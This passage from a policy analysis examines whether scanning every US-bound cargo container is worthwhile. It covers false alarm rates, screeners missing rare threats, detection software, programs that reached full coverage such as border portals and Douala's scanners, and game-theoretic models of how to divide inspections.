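Using the same 80 percent for both options is generous to Option 4, for the reason given above. The share that switches is unknown. It should be lower if CBP seizes the weapon, because the attackers would then need another one. It should be higher if they know in advance that every container is scanned, as they would under a public law. Switching also matters less if the other routes are harder or riskier.

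Blocking the other routes would cost more, and none of CBO's five options includes it. CBO (2020) expected CBP to be imaging every vehicle entering from Mexico near the end of the decade if funding continued at the same level, but not every vehicle from Canada until after 2030. While that gap remains, spending more than $2,000 per container to cover the smallest foreign seaports looks like poor value compared with imaging more trucks.

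## How much does a scan find when nearly every container is harmless?

Scanning every container would not catch every threat. An officer or software still has to recognize the threat in the image, and someone has to find time to follow up on every container that looks suspicious. Both jobs are harder when almost all the cargo is harmless.

### False alarms among 12 million containers

CBP now images about 220,000 of the roughly 12 million containers that arrive by sea each year. If the people or software reading the images wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, CBP would face about 2,200 needless searches a year. If it imaged every container, the same error rate would produce about 120,000, or nearly 330 a day.

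The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common threats are:

chance of a threat, given an alarm = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of containers that hold a threat, *h* is the share of threats the readers recognize, and *f* is the share of harmless containers they wrongly flag. The table assumes *h* is 80 percent and *f* is 1 percent.

| Containers with a threat | Threats found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
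|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96,000 | 118,800 | 45 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,600 | 119,880 | 7 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960 | 119,988 | 0.8 percent |
| 1 in 12 million | 0.8 | 120,000 | 1 in 150,000 |

If 1 container in 1,000 held contraband, about 7 in 100 searches would find it, which CBP might well think worthwhile. The last row is closer to the problem Congress had in mind. Officers would have to take 120,000 alarms a year seriously to have an 80 percent chance of finding a single nuclear weapon if one were shipped, and they would probably do this for decades without finding anything.

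Searches are slow and expensive. Officers must document each one well enough to use it as evidence, and must handle the goods carefully in case they are harmless and the owner claims compensation (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016, *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*). Henderson (2019), in *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, estimated that ports could feasibly flag at most a few percent of containers for further inspection. Even 3 percent of 12 million containers is 360,000, well above the number CBP now images.

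Inspectors can check an alarm with a second image or a second officer before searching the container. If that check cleared nine in ten of the false alarms, about 12,000 needless searches would remain. But it would probably clear some real threats too. If it cleared one in ten of the real threats the scan had flagged, the share of threats caught would fall from 80 to 72 percent.

CBP could also cut false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flagged a container, at the price of missing more threats. Suppose every image gets a suspicion score. The scores of harmless containers form a bell curve, and those of dangerous containers form another of the same width, centered three standard deviations higher. Moving the threshold would then have these effects:

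| Harmless containers flagged | False alarms a year | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 12,000 | 54 percent |
| 1 percent | 120,000 | 25 percent |
| 5 percent | 600,000 | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.2 million | 4 percent |

The curves are invented, but any detector faces this trade-off if some harmless cargo looks more suspicious than some dangerous cargo. A claimed detection rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate, since a machine that flagged every container would detect every threat. Better training or more information about the cargo would move the curves apart and reduce both errors. Blurred or incomplete images, like some from the port trials, would push the curves closer together.

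### Why people miss rare targets

Officers who read images have a threshold of their own, and it changes with how often they see a threat. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this by showing people sets of pictures and varying the share that contained a target. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that people in that experiment missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked.

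Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and researchers have since found it in searches of letters, baggage images, road scenes and medical scans. People who rarely see a target give up sooner and want more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of such experiments, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. They also raise fewer false alarms. In most of these experiments, their ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changes, so rarity has much the same effect as moving up a row in the table of thresholds.

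One early objection was that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "absent" button, pressed it too quickly, and would correct themselves if they got the chance. Slips may explain part of the effect in the laboratory, but they don't explain errors in a hospital well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12 percent.

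Many threats to cargo security are far rarer than cancer in a screening clinic. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game where players look for illegal items in X-ray images of airport baggage. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The gap could be smaller for trained officers, since most players were not professionals and some of the rare items may have been harder to see, but a nuclear weapon would be rarer than anything in the game.

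*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that US airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. There appears to be no comparable public test of customs officers reading cargo images. They are probably affected too, because their images are harder to search and they get little feedback about what they miss.

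Targeting has an advantage when threats are rare, because a good risk score makes them more common in the images that officers see. In the earlier example of 100,000 shipments with 100 threats and a lift of 10, about 1 in 100 of the roughly 2,000 marked shipments held a threat, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all shipments. Officers caught 16 threats by imaging the marked shipments, and would have caught 80 by imaging every shipment with the same skill. If threats being rarer among all shipments cut the officers' detection rate from 80 to 50 percent, they would catch 50 by imaging every shipment.

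So the low-prevalence effect could remove much of the gain from full coverage, but in this example the detection rate would have to fall below 16 percent to remove all of it. The extra false alarms may be the bigger problem. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, full coverage would produce 999 instead of 20, though perhaps somewhat fewer if rarity also made officers more reluctant to raise an alarm.

### Helping officers notice rare threats

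Researchers have tried many ways of making people search more carefully, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues list several. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not looked at made no difference, and neither did showing each picture in two halves. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Having two people read every picture reduced it in some experiments but not others, and would be expensive.

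The effect did disappear when researchers asked people which object looked most like a target, rather than whether a target was present. But people then pick an object in every picture, including the harmless ones. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

Kunar and colleagues tested whether telling people that they miss too much makes them miss less. Sixty volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of them with a cancer added. After each block of images, some volunteers read that most people missed 20 percent of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40 percent, whatever their real score. They then missed fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms and got no better at telling images with a cancer from those without. When the false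 feedback covered false alarms as well as misses, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. A customs service that puts pressure on its officers after a scandal could likewise end up with more searches and more threats found, but officers who read the images no better than before.

A more promising method is to mix in extra images that contain a known target. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among L shapes in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 pictures with a T and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier, less favorable experiment from 2007, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback also raised false alarms. The method may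 therefore sometimes just make people more willing to report a target.

In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the extra pictures mainly helped them find whichever letter those pictures showed more often. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more readily at objects resembling that letter, rather than inspecting more objects overall. Inserting images of drugs into customs officers' work might therefore help them find drugs but do little to help them find weapons.

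Many airports already insert fictional threats into the images of real bags, a method known as threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. For cargo, measuring performance may be the most valuable use, because seizures alone cannot show how much officers miss. *Modelling and Analysing Cargo Screening Processes* (Siebers, Menachof and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Calais, where more than 900,000 trucks bound for Britain crossed the border in the year to April 2008. Officers found people hiding in about 0.2 percent of them, or roughly 1,800, but nobody knew how many people got through. Makers of the detection equipment claimed success rates close to 100 percent, but Siebers and colleagues noted that experience in the field was "somewhat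 different". They found no independent benchmark for a whole cargo-checking process.

CBP could estimate how many threats its officers miss by inserting images of threats at random into their normal work. It could then use that estimate to correct its accuracy figures for the risk score.

### Software that reads the images

Software can apply the same threshold to every image, without the boredom that affects human inspectors. But cargo images are hard to analyze, and in their 2016 review, Rogers and colleagues called the field relatively immature. A 40-foot container has more than 1,000 times the volume of a cabin bag, its contents are more cluttered, and the object of interest may fill only a tiny part of the image.

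Developers also had many images of harmless cargo but very few of real threats. They staged some threat images, which was slow and expensive, and then inserted the threats into images of ordinary cargo. A test on these combined images can be misleading if the inserted object does not match the noise and blur around it, because a person or program may learn to spot the insertion instead of the threat.

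Early software was good at finding large, distinctive objects. *Data Augmentation of Backscatter X-ray Images for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Cargo Inspection* describes two programs by Jaccard and colleagues that looked for cars in container images, since smugglers ship stolen cars under false descriptions. Both found every car in the test. The first had a false alarm rate of 1.23 percent, and the second, which used a neural network, had 0.22 percent. Across 12 million containers, those rates would produce about 148,000 and 26,000 false alarms. The programs are about a decade old, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so current software should detect cars at least as well. The results are weak evidence of how well software can find smaller contraband.

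As long as officers make the final decision, the result also depends on how they respond to the software. *Science & Security* (2017), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research organization that also provides training software, reports a test with 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees. They examined real cargo images into which researchers had inserted cigarettes, weapons and imitation drugs. One group trained for four months without software assistance, and another trained with frames that marked suspicious areas. The real software was unfinished, so experts placed the frames by hand to mark 75 percent of the illicit goods and, wrongly, 25 percent of the images that contained no illicit goods.

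Training improved detection, and the frames improved it further, without raising the officers' false alarm rate. The frames helped most with guns, possibly because the guns were small and easy to overlook.

However, a quarter of the test images contained illicit goods, so half of the software's alarms were right. If only 1 in 1,000 containers held illicit goods, the same software would raise about 3 million false alarms in 12 million containers, and only about 1 alarm in 330 would be right. Officers might soon learn to ignore the alarms. The test is good evidence that marking an image can help people search it, but not that it would help as much at a real port.

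Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In another part of the test, the software covered only one section of the container, and officers who used it found more of the goods there but missed more elsewhere. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) describes a similar problem in a test of 112 airport screeners, whose software marked possible explosives. When it marked a harmless area in a bag with a knife elsewhere, screeners were more likely to miss the knife. They still found over 90 percent of the explosives. CASRA recommends clearly instructing screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm, but so many other attempts to make people search thoroughly have failed that instructions may not be enough.

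Another option is to let software clear the images that look harmless, so that officers read only the rest. Suppose 1 container in 1,000 holds a threat, and the software flags 90 percent of threats and 5 percent of harmless containers. Officers would then read about 610,000 images instead of 12 million, and about 1 in 57 would contain a threat instead of 1 in 1,000. However, the software would clear 1,200 of the 12,000 threats without an officer looking at their images.

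Software could also combine targeting with full imaging. Rogers and colleagues suggest imaging all cargo with fast machines, such as rail scanners that work on trains moving at up to 60 kilometers an hour, and adding the software's findings to the risk assessment. Officers would still examine only a few selected containers closely, but the risk score would depend less on what companies write in their documents.

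### Ordinary cargo that resembles a nuclear threat

For nuclear weapons, the false alarm rate depends on how much harmless cargo looks like a weapon in a scan image. Henderson measured this with 122,500 images of real containers that had entered a European port by rail, about a fifth of them empty. Henderson simulated how various nuclear and radiological threats would appear to the scanner, then used software to count the containers that held an object at least as large and dense as each threat. Since the real cargo presumably contained no such threats, each match counted as a false alarm.

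The false alarm rate was about 2 percent or less for a broad class of threats, including complete nuclear weapons. Some false alarms came from parts of the container's own frame. Better software could ignore these, which Henderson thought could bring the rate below 1 percent for the larger threats. The method was impractical for smaller items because so much ordinary cargo resembled them.

With 12 million containers a year, a 2 percent false alarm rate would produce 240,000 false alarms, and a 1 percent rate would produce 120,000. The 1 percent rate is within Henderson's limit of a few percent and close to what Bakshi and colleagues assumed for the X-ray machines in their simulation of full scanning, which makes their assumption look more reasonable. But officers would still have to resolve these alarms without ever having seen a real one, so the low-prevalence effect could return at this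 second check.

Henderson concluded that existing imaging machines, used with radiation detectors, were more useful against nuclear smuggling than experts had recognized, and that governments should reconsider their focus on developing more specialized equipment. The study is stronger evidence about false alarms than about detection, because the cargo was real but the threats were simulated. Its false alarm rates apply only to cargo like that in the sample. A port that ships a lot of dense material, such as ore from a nearby mine, could have many more false alarms.

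## Where has full coverage been reached, and what made it possible?

Foreign ports never scanned every US-bound container, but nearly every item in some other large cargo flows is physically checked. The table compares six flows by the cost of one check, who does it, whether all traffic must pass through one place, and what happens after an alarm.

| Flow and kind of check | Coverage | Cost of one check | Who does it | Place all traffic must pass | After an alarm |
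|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea containers leaving US ports, radiation | About 99 percent | Low: trucks drive past a detector | CBP | Exit gate | Second check, about 15 minutes |
| Rail containers entering the US, imaging | 99 percent | Low: the train keeps moving | CBP | The track | Officers stop the train or set the container aside |
| Cargo on passenger flights, physical check | 100 percent required | Depends on size and packing | Airlines, shippers, freight companies | Handover to the airline | Cargo presumably stays off the flight |
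| Trucks from Mexico, imaging | 32 percent in February 2025 | Perhaps $2 | CBP | Inspection booths | Further inspection |
| Cars from Mexico, imaging | 9 percent in February 2025 | Perhaps $2 | CBP | Inspection booths, some with no room for machines | Further inspection |
| Containers at Douala, Cameroon, imaging | Nearly all | Under a minute of machine time | Private operator and customs | Terminal entrance for exports, inspection site for imports | Search and corrected duties |

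### Radiation detection at US seaports

CBP could scan about 99 percent of sea containers with radiation monitors because trucks already have to leave the port through a gate. The monitors also raise an alarm automatically, so nobody has to read an image. At Singapore and Salalah, most US-bound containers never passed through a gate.

Even at American ports, the gate did not suit all traffic. Some terminals move containers with straddle carriers, tall vehicles that hold a container between their legs. CBP needed a special monitor for these, according to *Straddle Carrier Radiation Portal Monitoring*.

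The main burden is false alarms from naturally radioactive goods, because officers have to check each of those containers again. PNNL, a Department of Energy laboratory, developed better settings for the monitors (PNNL, 2016). From April 2014, CBP introduced them at the top 26 seaports and 16 critical land crossings. Alarm rates fell by an average of 78 percent at the seaports and 44 percent at the crossings. Marine Link put the total saving at over 230,000 alarms and 57,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm.

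These figures allow a rough upper estimate of the alarm rate per container. If all 230,000 avoided alarms had been at seaports, a 78 percent cut would mean that alarms there fell from about 295,000 a year to 65,000. With 12 million containers a year, the rate would have fallen from about 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The true rates were probably lower, since some of the avoided alarms were at land crossings. At 15 minutes each, 65,000 alarms would take about 16,000 hours a year, or the work of about nine full-time officers. In their simulation of full scanning, Bakshi and colleagues assumed that monitors would flag 5 percent of containers, which now looks pessimistic.

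Fewer alarms are an improvement only if the monitors still detect real threats as reliably, and the public figures are not enough to tell whether they do. Later attempts to reduce nuisance alarms have had mixed results. In 2016, when some monitors were reaching the end of their expected 13-year life, GAO reported that DHS planned to improve the fleet to produce 99 percent fewer nuisance alarms. But GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that, according to CBP officials, the replacements were late and produced more nuisance alarms in tests than originally planned. CBP has also added machine-learning software to at least 60 existing seaport monitors. Officials said it had reduced nuisance alarms at one port, according to HSToday.

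High coverage also depends on keeping the equipment working. DHS OIG (2013) found that one DHS office bought the monitors and maintained them for a year before CBP took over. It recommended that a single office manage the whole program and that DHS track how much each seaport used its monitors. After a complaint to its hotline, the inspector general audited the program again. The title of the resulting report, DHS OIG's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal Monitor Systems* (2022), suggests that problems remained. The 99 percent figure counts containers that pass a monitor, but a scan is less useful if the monitor is in poor condition.

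### Cargo on passenger aircraft

The 2007 act that ordered the scanning of sea containers also required DHS to screen 50 percent of the cargo on passenger aircraft by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. GAO's *Aviation Security* explains that "screening" in the act means a physical examination or a non-intrusive method of assessing whether the cargo is a threat, so it is much closer to an examination than to CBP's review of shipping data.

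The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency in charge, and the air cargo industry argued for selecting cargo by risk. Congress chose full coverage anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Air Cargo Shipments, Operations, and Facilities*. TSA then set up a voluntary program that let approved companies check cargo themselves.

Certifying shippers helped because TSA had not found a technology for checking cargo already packed into the containers that wide-body aircraft carry. A shipper can check individual boxes before packing them together, whereas an airline might have to take the whole load apart. The program also spread the work among many companies instead of leaving it all to airports and TSA staff.

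Security Magazine's *TSA to Miss Air Cargo Screening Deadline* reported that TSA had raised coverage of domestic cargo from 50 to 75 percent by May 2010, but that few companies had joined the program. TSA later reported that it had met the August deadline for domestic cargo. Inbound international cargo took longer. According to Air Cargo Next, TSA first set a deadline of December 31, 2011, then moved it to December 3, 2012, after hearing from the industry.

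A reported rate of 100 percent could have included cargo that nobody had checked, either because the rules exempted it or because the airline's records were wrong. In 2010, about 96 percent of inbound cargo arrived in shrink wrap and was often exempt from the check. TSA officials also told GAO that the figures international airlines reported about their own cargo were difficult to verify.

When the government certifies companies to screen cargo, it must still check the companies. In 2010, GAO recommended that TSA set milestones for finishing a study of the staff it needed for these checks. By 2021, TSA was inspecting airlines to see whether they followed its rules on accepting, guarding and screening cargo, according to GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021). These inspections don't measure how many bombs the procedures would find.

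TSA also assessed a computed tomography scanner in the field from January 2020 to April 2021. The scanner makes images of a package, and a computer searches them for signs of explosives. Such tests are supposed to establish the scanner's detection rate, false alarm rate and reliability before TSA certifies it, but auditors found the assessment incomplete, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*.

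Congress could impose full coverage on air cargo more easily than on sea cargo because airlines and shippers could do the work, and an airline could refuse an unchecked load. In 2012, the 100 percent rule also did not apply to US-bound flights that carried only cargo, so companies could use those flights for cargo that was difficult to check. The scanning order for sea containers has no similar exemption for ships without passengers.

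### Trains, trucks and cars at the land border

CBP images 99 percent of the rail cargo that enters the United States, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025). The report counts 3.6 million rail containers in fiscal 2024, about 16 times the number of sea containers that CBP images. Each train rolls slowly through a machine while an officer reviews the images. Because trains cannot leave their tracks, 25 machines cover almost all of this traffic. Following up on an alarm is harder because officers may have to stop the train or have the suspicious container separated at a railyard.

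Road traffic is a much larger task, with 98.4 million cars and 13 million commercial vehicles in fiscal 2024. Until 2020, CBP generally imaged only vehicles that officers had sent for further inspection after an interview. It then began putting X-ray portals in front of the inspection booths, so every vehicle in a lane passes through one, though drivers can choose an opt-out lane. The portals for trucks use weak X-rays on the cab and stronger ones on the trailer, so the driver can stay inside, which speeds up the check.

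On the border with Mexico, the share of cars that CBP imaged rose from 2 percent in fiscal 2020 to 8 percent in fiscal 2024 and about 9 percent by February 2025. The share of commercial vehicles rose from 16 percent to 27 percent and then to about 32 percent over the same period. The 2021 law on land crossings required CBP to write a plan to reach 100 percent by 2027. According to CBO's *H.R. 5273, Securing America's Ports Act* (2020), the bill did not require CBP to achieve that goal.

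The cost of imaging each vehicle is not the main obstacle at land crossings. In 2023, CBP estimated that future imaging systems for these crossings, including those needed for full coverage, would cost $3.7 billion from fiscal 2022 through 2040. Spread over every car, truck and rail container that would cross in that period if traffic stayed at fiscal 2024 levels, that is about $1.70 each. The real cost would be higher because full coverage would come only partway through the period, and the estimate may not include the officers who read the images. Even several times that amount would be far below the $80 to $220 that CBO estimated for scanning a sea container abroad.

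Installation has been more difficult. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO testimony from January 2026, reports that CBP's estimate for installing one truck portal rose from $1.3 million in fiscal 2020 to $4.1 million in fiscal 2023, and that each remaining installation would cost $4.2 million to $9.7 million. The price of the truck portal itself rose only from $4.0 million to $4.3 million, and the price of a car portal fell from $2.2 million to $1.2 million, so construction explains most of the increase. At one rail crossing in El Paso, CBP first expected to spend about $4 million in total, then found that it needed another $17.6 million.

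CBP told Congress that $520 million would let it image 40 percent of cars and 90 percent of commercial vehicles on the southwest border. A year later it asked for about $221 million more and lowered the goal for commercial vehicles to 70 percent. By February 2025, 52 of the 153 planned systems were fully operational, and CBP did not expect to finish the rest until December 2029. CBP estimated that full coverage of both land borders would require 434 systems.

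Each portal also needs people to read its images. At all four field offices GAO visited, officials said they sometimes had too few staff to use the new systems fully, and some truck portals stood idle during a visit. At one minute per image, reading images of all 111 million cars and trucks would take nearly 1.9 million hours a year, the work of about 1,000 full-time officers. That is about 3 percent of the nearly 34,000 people in the CBP office that runs the ports of entry, which is a large but not impossible commitment. CBP hopes to need fewer officers by sending images to regional centers and using software to find anomalies.

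Breakdowns have wasted some of CBP's existing capacity. In fiscal 2024, its large imaging systems were available 90 percent of the time on average, below the target of 95 percent. An earlier inspector general review found that 166 of 361 systems along the Mexican border had been out of order at some point between fiscal 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. In September 2024, CBP added penalties for contractors to its maintenance agreements.

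Space is the hardest problem. CBP's plans left out nine southwest border crossings that handled 29 million cars in fiscal 2024, or 38 percent of the cars at that border. They include San Ysidro and Otay Mesa in California, the two busiest in the country. CBP said San Ysidro, Otay Mesa and the DeConcini crossing in Arizona had no room for the scanning machines in front of the booths. At crossings like these, the machines can also interfere with the radiation detectors, so adding full scanning coverage can disrupt full radiation coverage.

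According to GAO, DHS planned to test a fix for the interference at a large southwest crossing by the end of 2026. If it works, CBP expects to start installing it in 2028. Where there still isn't enough space, CBP may put the machines after the booths.

CBP has since dropped its 2015 target of inspecting all "high-risk" trucks and containers. Officials had told GAO they did not know how their predecessors meant to define "high-risk". GAO recommended clear definitions, but CBP instead replaced this target and a similar one for "targeted" cargo with the average length of a machine breakdown and the average time between breakdowns. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation in 2026. The new measures help CBP manage its machines, but they cannot show how much high-risk cargo went uninspected.

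In January 2026, Sabatino told Congress that CBP aimed to image 40 percent of cars and 70 percent of commercial vehicles on the southwest border by the end of September. CBP had earlier promised a dramatic increase in scanning for fiscal 2023, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Still Targeting FY ’23 For Dramatic Increase In Scanning Of Cars*. It now has more money, including over $1 billion from a 2025 law for imaging systems, artificial intelligence and other support. In June, US Senator Hassan (2026) asked CBP for its current rates and its plans at the three crowded crossings. No public figure appears to show whether CBP met the September target.

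### Douala and Antwerp

The port of Douala in Cameroon images nearly every container, both imports and exports, which CBP's partners could not do at most foreign ports. *Scanner inspection of containers* (Pekassa Nsangou, 2026) describes how this happened. In 2005, the port began using one mobile scanner for high-risk containers near the end of customs clearance. The government ordered systematic imaging in October 2016 and replaced the mobile scanner with two large fixed ones for imports. It added a scanner for exports in 2017 and another in 2021, which began operating in March 2022.

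Each of the four machines can image up to 100 containers an hour. The terminal admits export containers only after imaging, so exporters cannot easily avoid the check. Imports go to an inspection site straight after unloading. Customs officers usually search the few kinds of container that do not fit the machines, such as tanks and those without side walls.

In Cameroon, a private company runs the scanners, and software compares the images with the manifest and customs declaration. In one case, an importer had declared only the vehicles in a container, but the image led officers to other goods and more duty. In another, an exporter had declared squared logs as tax-exempt sawn timber. These mismatches are much more common than nuclear weapons, and finding one can bring in revenue, which gives Cameroon its own reason to keep the system going.

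In 2025, officers in the Littoral 1 customs district used scanner images to find almost 90 percent of the declarations that needed correction. This is good evidence that officers use the images, but weaker evidence that scanning every container finds more fraud than scanning selected ones, because Pekassa Nsangou, who works for Cameroon's customs service, doesn't compare the number of corrections before and after 2016. When almost every container has an image, images will play a part in most discoveries.

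Declarations for imaged containers took an average of about 1.2 days to process in 2025, and processing times had gradually improved while trade grew. But a "scanners crisis" in early 2026 showed that technical or contractual failures could quickly slow the port. If every container has to be scanned, a broken scanner delays ordinary traffic as well as suspicious cargo.

Belgium plans a narrower form of full coverage at the port of Antwerp by imaging all containers from Latin America. A higher share of these images should show cocaine than if all the port's traffic were imaged, which might also make officers less likely to overlook it. However, this is still a form of targeting, based on origin instead of a risk score. Smugglers could avoid the rule by sending cocaine through a port on another continent, unless customs also traced where the cargo had come from.

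### Did more coverage bring more seizures?

The new portals on the US land border offer a partial test, because they image vehicles before an officer decides which ones look suspicious. The table uses GAO's figures to estimate the referrals and seizures they would produce if CBP imaged every vehicle on the southwest border. The estimates assume that the portals account for the whole increase in coverage since fiscal 2020. The referral estimates use the increase as of fiscal 2024, which was 6 percent of cars and 11 percent of commercial vehicles. The seizure estimates use the increase as of February 2025, which was 7 percent of cars and 16 percent of commercial vehicles.

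| | Cars | Commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals for further inspection, fiscal 2024 | Almost 28,000 | Over 15,000 |
| Seizures, May 2024 to May 2025 | 48 | 34 |
| Referrals per seizure | About 580 | About 440 |
| Drugs seized | Over 1,100 kg | Over 9,400 kg |
| Estimated referrals a year at full coverage | 470,000 | 140,000 |
| Estimated seizures a year at full coverage | 690 | 210 |
| Estimated drugs seized a year at full coverage | 16,000 kg | 59,000 kg |

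At full coverage, officers would therefore have to inspect about 600,000 referred vehicles a year to make 900 seizures. They would find about 75,000 kilograms of drugs, compared with the roughly 87,000 kilograms that CBP seized by all methods at southwest land crossings in fiscal 2025. On these figures, the extra coverage would find drugs, but officers would inspect hundreds of referred vehicles for each seizure.

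The estimate could easily be too high. CBP considered risk when it chose where to put the first portals, so those lanes may have more smuggling than average. Officers would have caught some of these vehicles anyway, and a few very large truckloads could account for much of the total weight. The estimate could also be too low, because smugglers can currently choose a lane or crossing without a portal. With only 34 truck seizures, even its rough size is uncertain.

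At Calexico, California, an officer saw anomalies in a portal's image of a car in a trusted-traveler lane, and a further inspection found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine. Without the image, officers might have waved the driver through, since people in these lanes have already passed a background check.

Older figures strongly support choosing vehicles carefully. According to a CBP plan cited by GAO, imaging about 2 percent of cars during further inspection accounted for more than 90 percent of drug seizures from fiscal 2017 through 2021. This shows that officers were good at choosing cars, but not that the other 98 percent held few drugs, because CBP was much less likely to find drugs in those. Total seizures also depend on how much smugglers send, so even if seizures rose steadily with coverage, that would not prove that imaging caused the increase.

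The figures suggest that CBP should give trucks priority. The average portal seizure was about 280 kilograms from a truck or other commercial vehicle and 23 from a car, and there are far fewer trucks to image. Some of the best places to add coverage may be the crowded crossings where CBP has not yet found room for the machines. In fiscal 2020, San Ysidro, Otay Mesa and Nogales accounted for nearly 40 percent of all seizures at land crossings, although CBP imaged less than 1 percent of car traffic there.

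## How should a limited number of inspections be divided if smugglers can adapt?

If customs concentrates its inspections on one kind of shipment, some smugglers will switch to another. Officers using a risk score that worked well last year may therefore find much less contraband this year.

### When concentrating stops working

Suppose 100,000 shipments arrive each month. A risk score flags 10,000 of them, customs trusts the other 90,000, and there are enough officers for 5,000 examinations. If they examine only flagged shipments, they examine half of these. Let *s* be the share of smuggling that is in the trusted group, and suppose an examination always finds the goods. Then:

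share of smuggling caught = 0.5 × (1 − *s*)

If officers picked 5,000 shipments at random instead, they would catch 5 percent of smuggling wherever it was. The two methods catch the same amount when 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.05, which means 90 percent of smuggling is in the trusted group (*s* = 0.9). If 20 percent is in that group, inspecting only flagged shipments catches 40 percent of smuggling, eight times as much as random choice. If the trusted group's share rises to 95 percent, inspecting only flagged shipments catches 2.5 percent, half as much as random choice, and at 100 percent it catches nothing.

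The break-even point is 90 percent because the trusted group makes up 90 percent of traffic. Hiring more officers would not change it, and neither would missing a fifth of the threats in examined shipments, since that would reduce both catches by the same proportion. At the break-even point, smuggled goods are split between the groups in the same proportions as ordinary goods, so the score has a lift of 1. CBP's 2012 figures gave a lift of 1.75, which is not far above 1.

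### The price of random checks

Customs could reserve some examinations for trusted shipments and choose those shipments at random. The table shows what this would do to the catch.

| Examinations reserved for trusted shipments | Flagged shipments examined | Trusted shipments examined | Caught if 20 percent of smuggling is in the trusted group | Caught if 90 percent is | Caught if all of it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
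| None | 50 percent | None | 40 percent | 5 percent | None |
| 500 | 45 percent | 0.6 percent | 36 percent | 5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 40 percent | 1.1 percent | 32 percent | 5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 2,500 | 25 percent | 2.8 percent | 21 percent | 5 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 4,500 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Random checks of the trusted group catch little even if smugglers move there, and they leave fewer examinations for flagged shipments. Reserving 1,000 examinations for these checks lowers the share of smuggling caught from 40 to 32 percent if a fifth of smuggling is in the trusted group, and raises it from zero to only 1.1 percent if all of it has moved there. Suppose officials see a 1 in 5 chance that all of it has moved, and otherwise expect 20 percent to be in the trusted group. On average, they expect 36 percent to be there. That is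 far below the 90 percent at which random checks would catch as much, so they would still expect to catch more by examining only flagged shipments.

A better argument for random checks is that they change what smugglers do. If customs never examines trusted shipments, even a life sentence will not deter someone who uses them. If it examines them at a rate *q*, smuggling stops being profitable on average when:

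*q* × loss if caught ≥ (1 − *q*) × profit if not caught

To deter a smuggler, the loss from being caught has to be at least 89 times the profit from one shipment at an inspection rate of 1.1 percent, or 19 times at 5 percent. Prison or the end of a profitable business could cost a smuggler that much. Repeated shipments add to the risk. Even at the 1.1 percent rate, a smuggler sending one trusted shipment a month would have about a 13 percent chance of getting caught within a year. Random checks also show what the risk score misses.

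### When each side responds to the other

Game theory can help work out how many inspections each group should get. In an inspection game, an inspector divides a limited budget among several sites or groups, and a violator decides whether and where to break the rules. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

In the example, suppose a successful shipment is worth 1 to a smuggler and a caught one is worth nothing. Getting a shipment into the trusted group costs *k*, whether or not it gets through. If officers examine a share *f* of flagged shipments and *t* of trusted ones, the smuggler expects to gain 1 − *f* from a flagged shipment and 1 − *k* − *t* from a trusted one. These are equal when *f* − *t* = *k*. With enough officers to examine 5 percent of all shipments, this gives:

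*f* = 0.05 + 0.9*k*

*t* = 0.05 − 0.1*k*

| Cost of moving to the trusted group, as a share of a successful shipment's value | Flagged shipments examined | Trusted shipments examined | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | 5 percent | Uniform |
| 20 percent | 23 percent | 3 percent | Weighted |
| 40 percent | 41 percent | 1 percent | Weighted |
| 50 percent or more | 50 percent | None | Concentrated |

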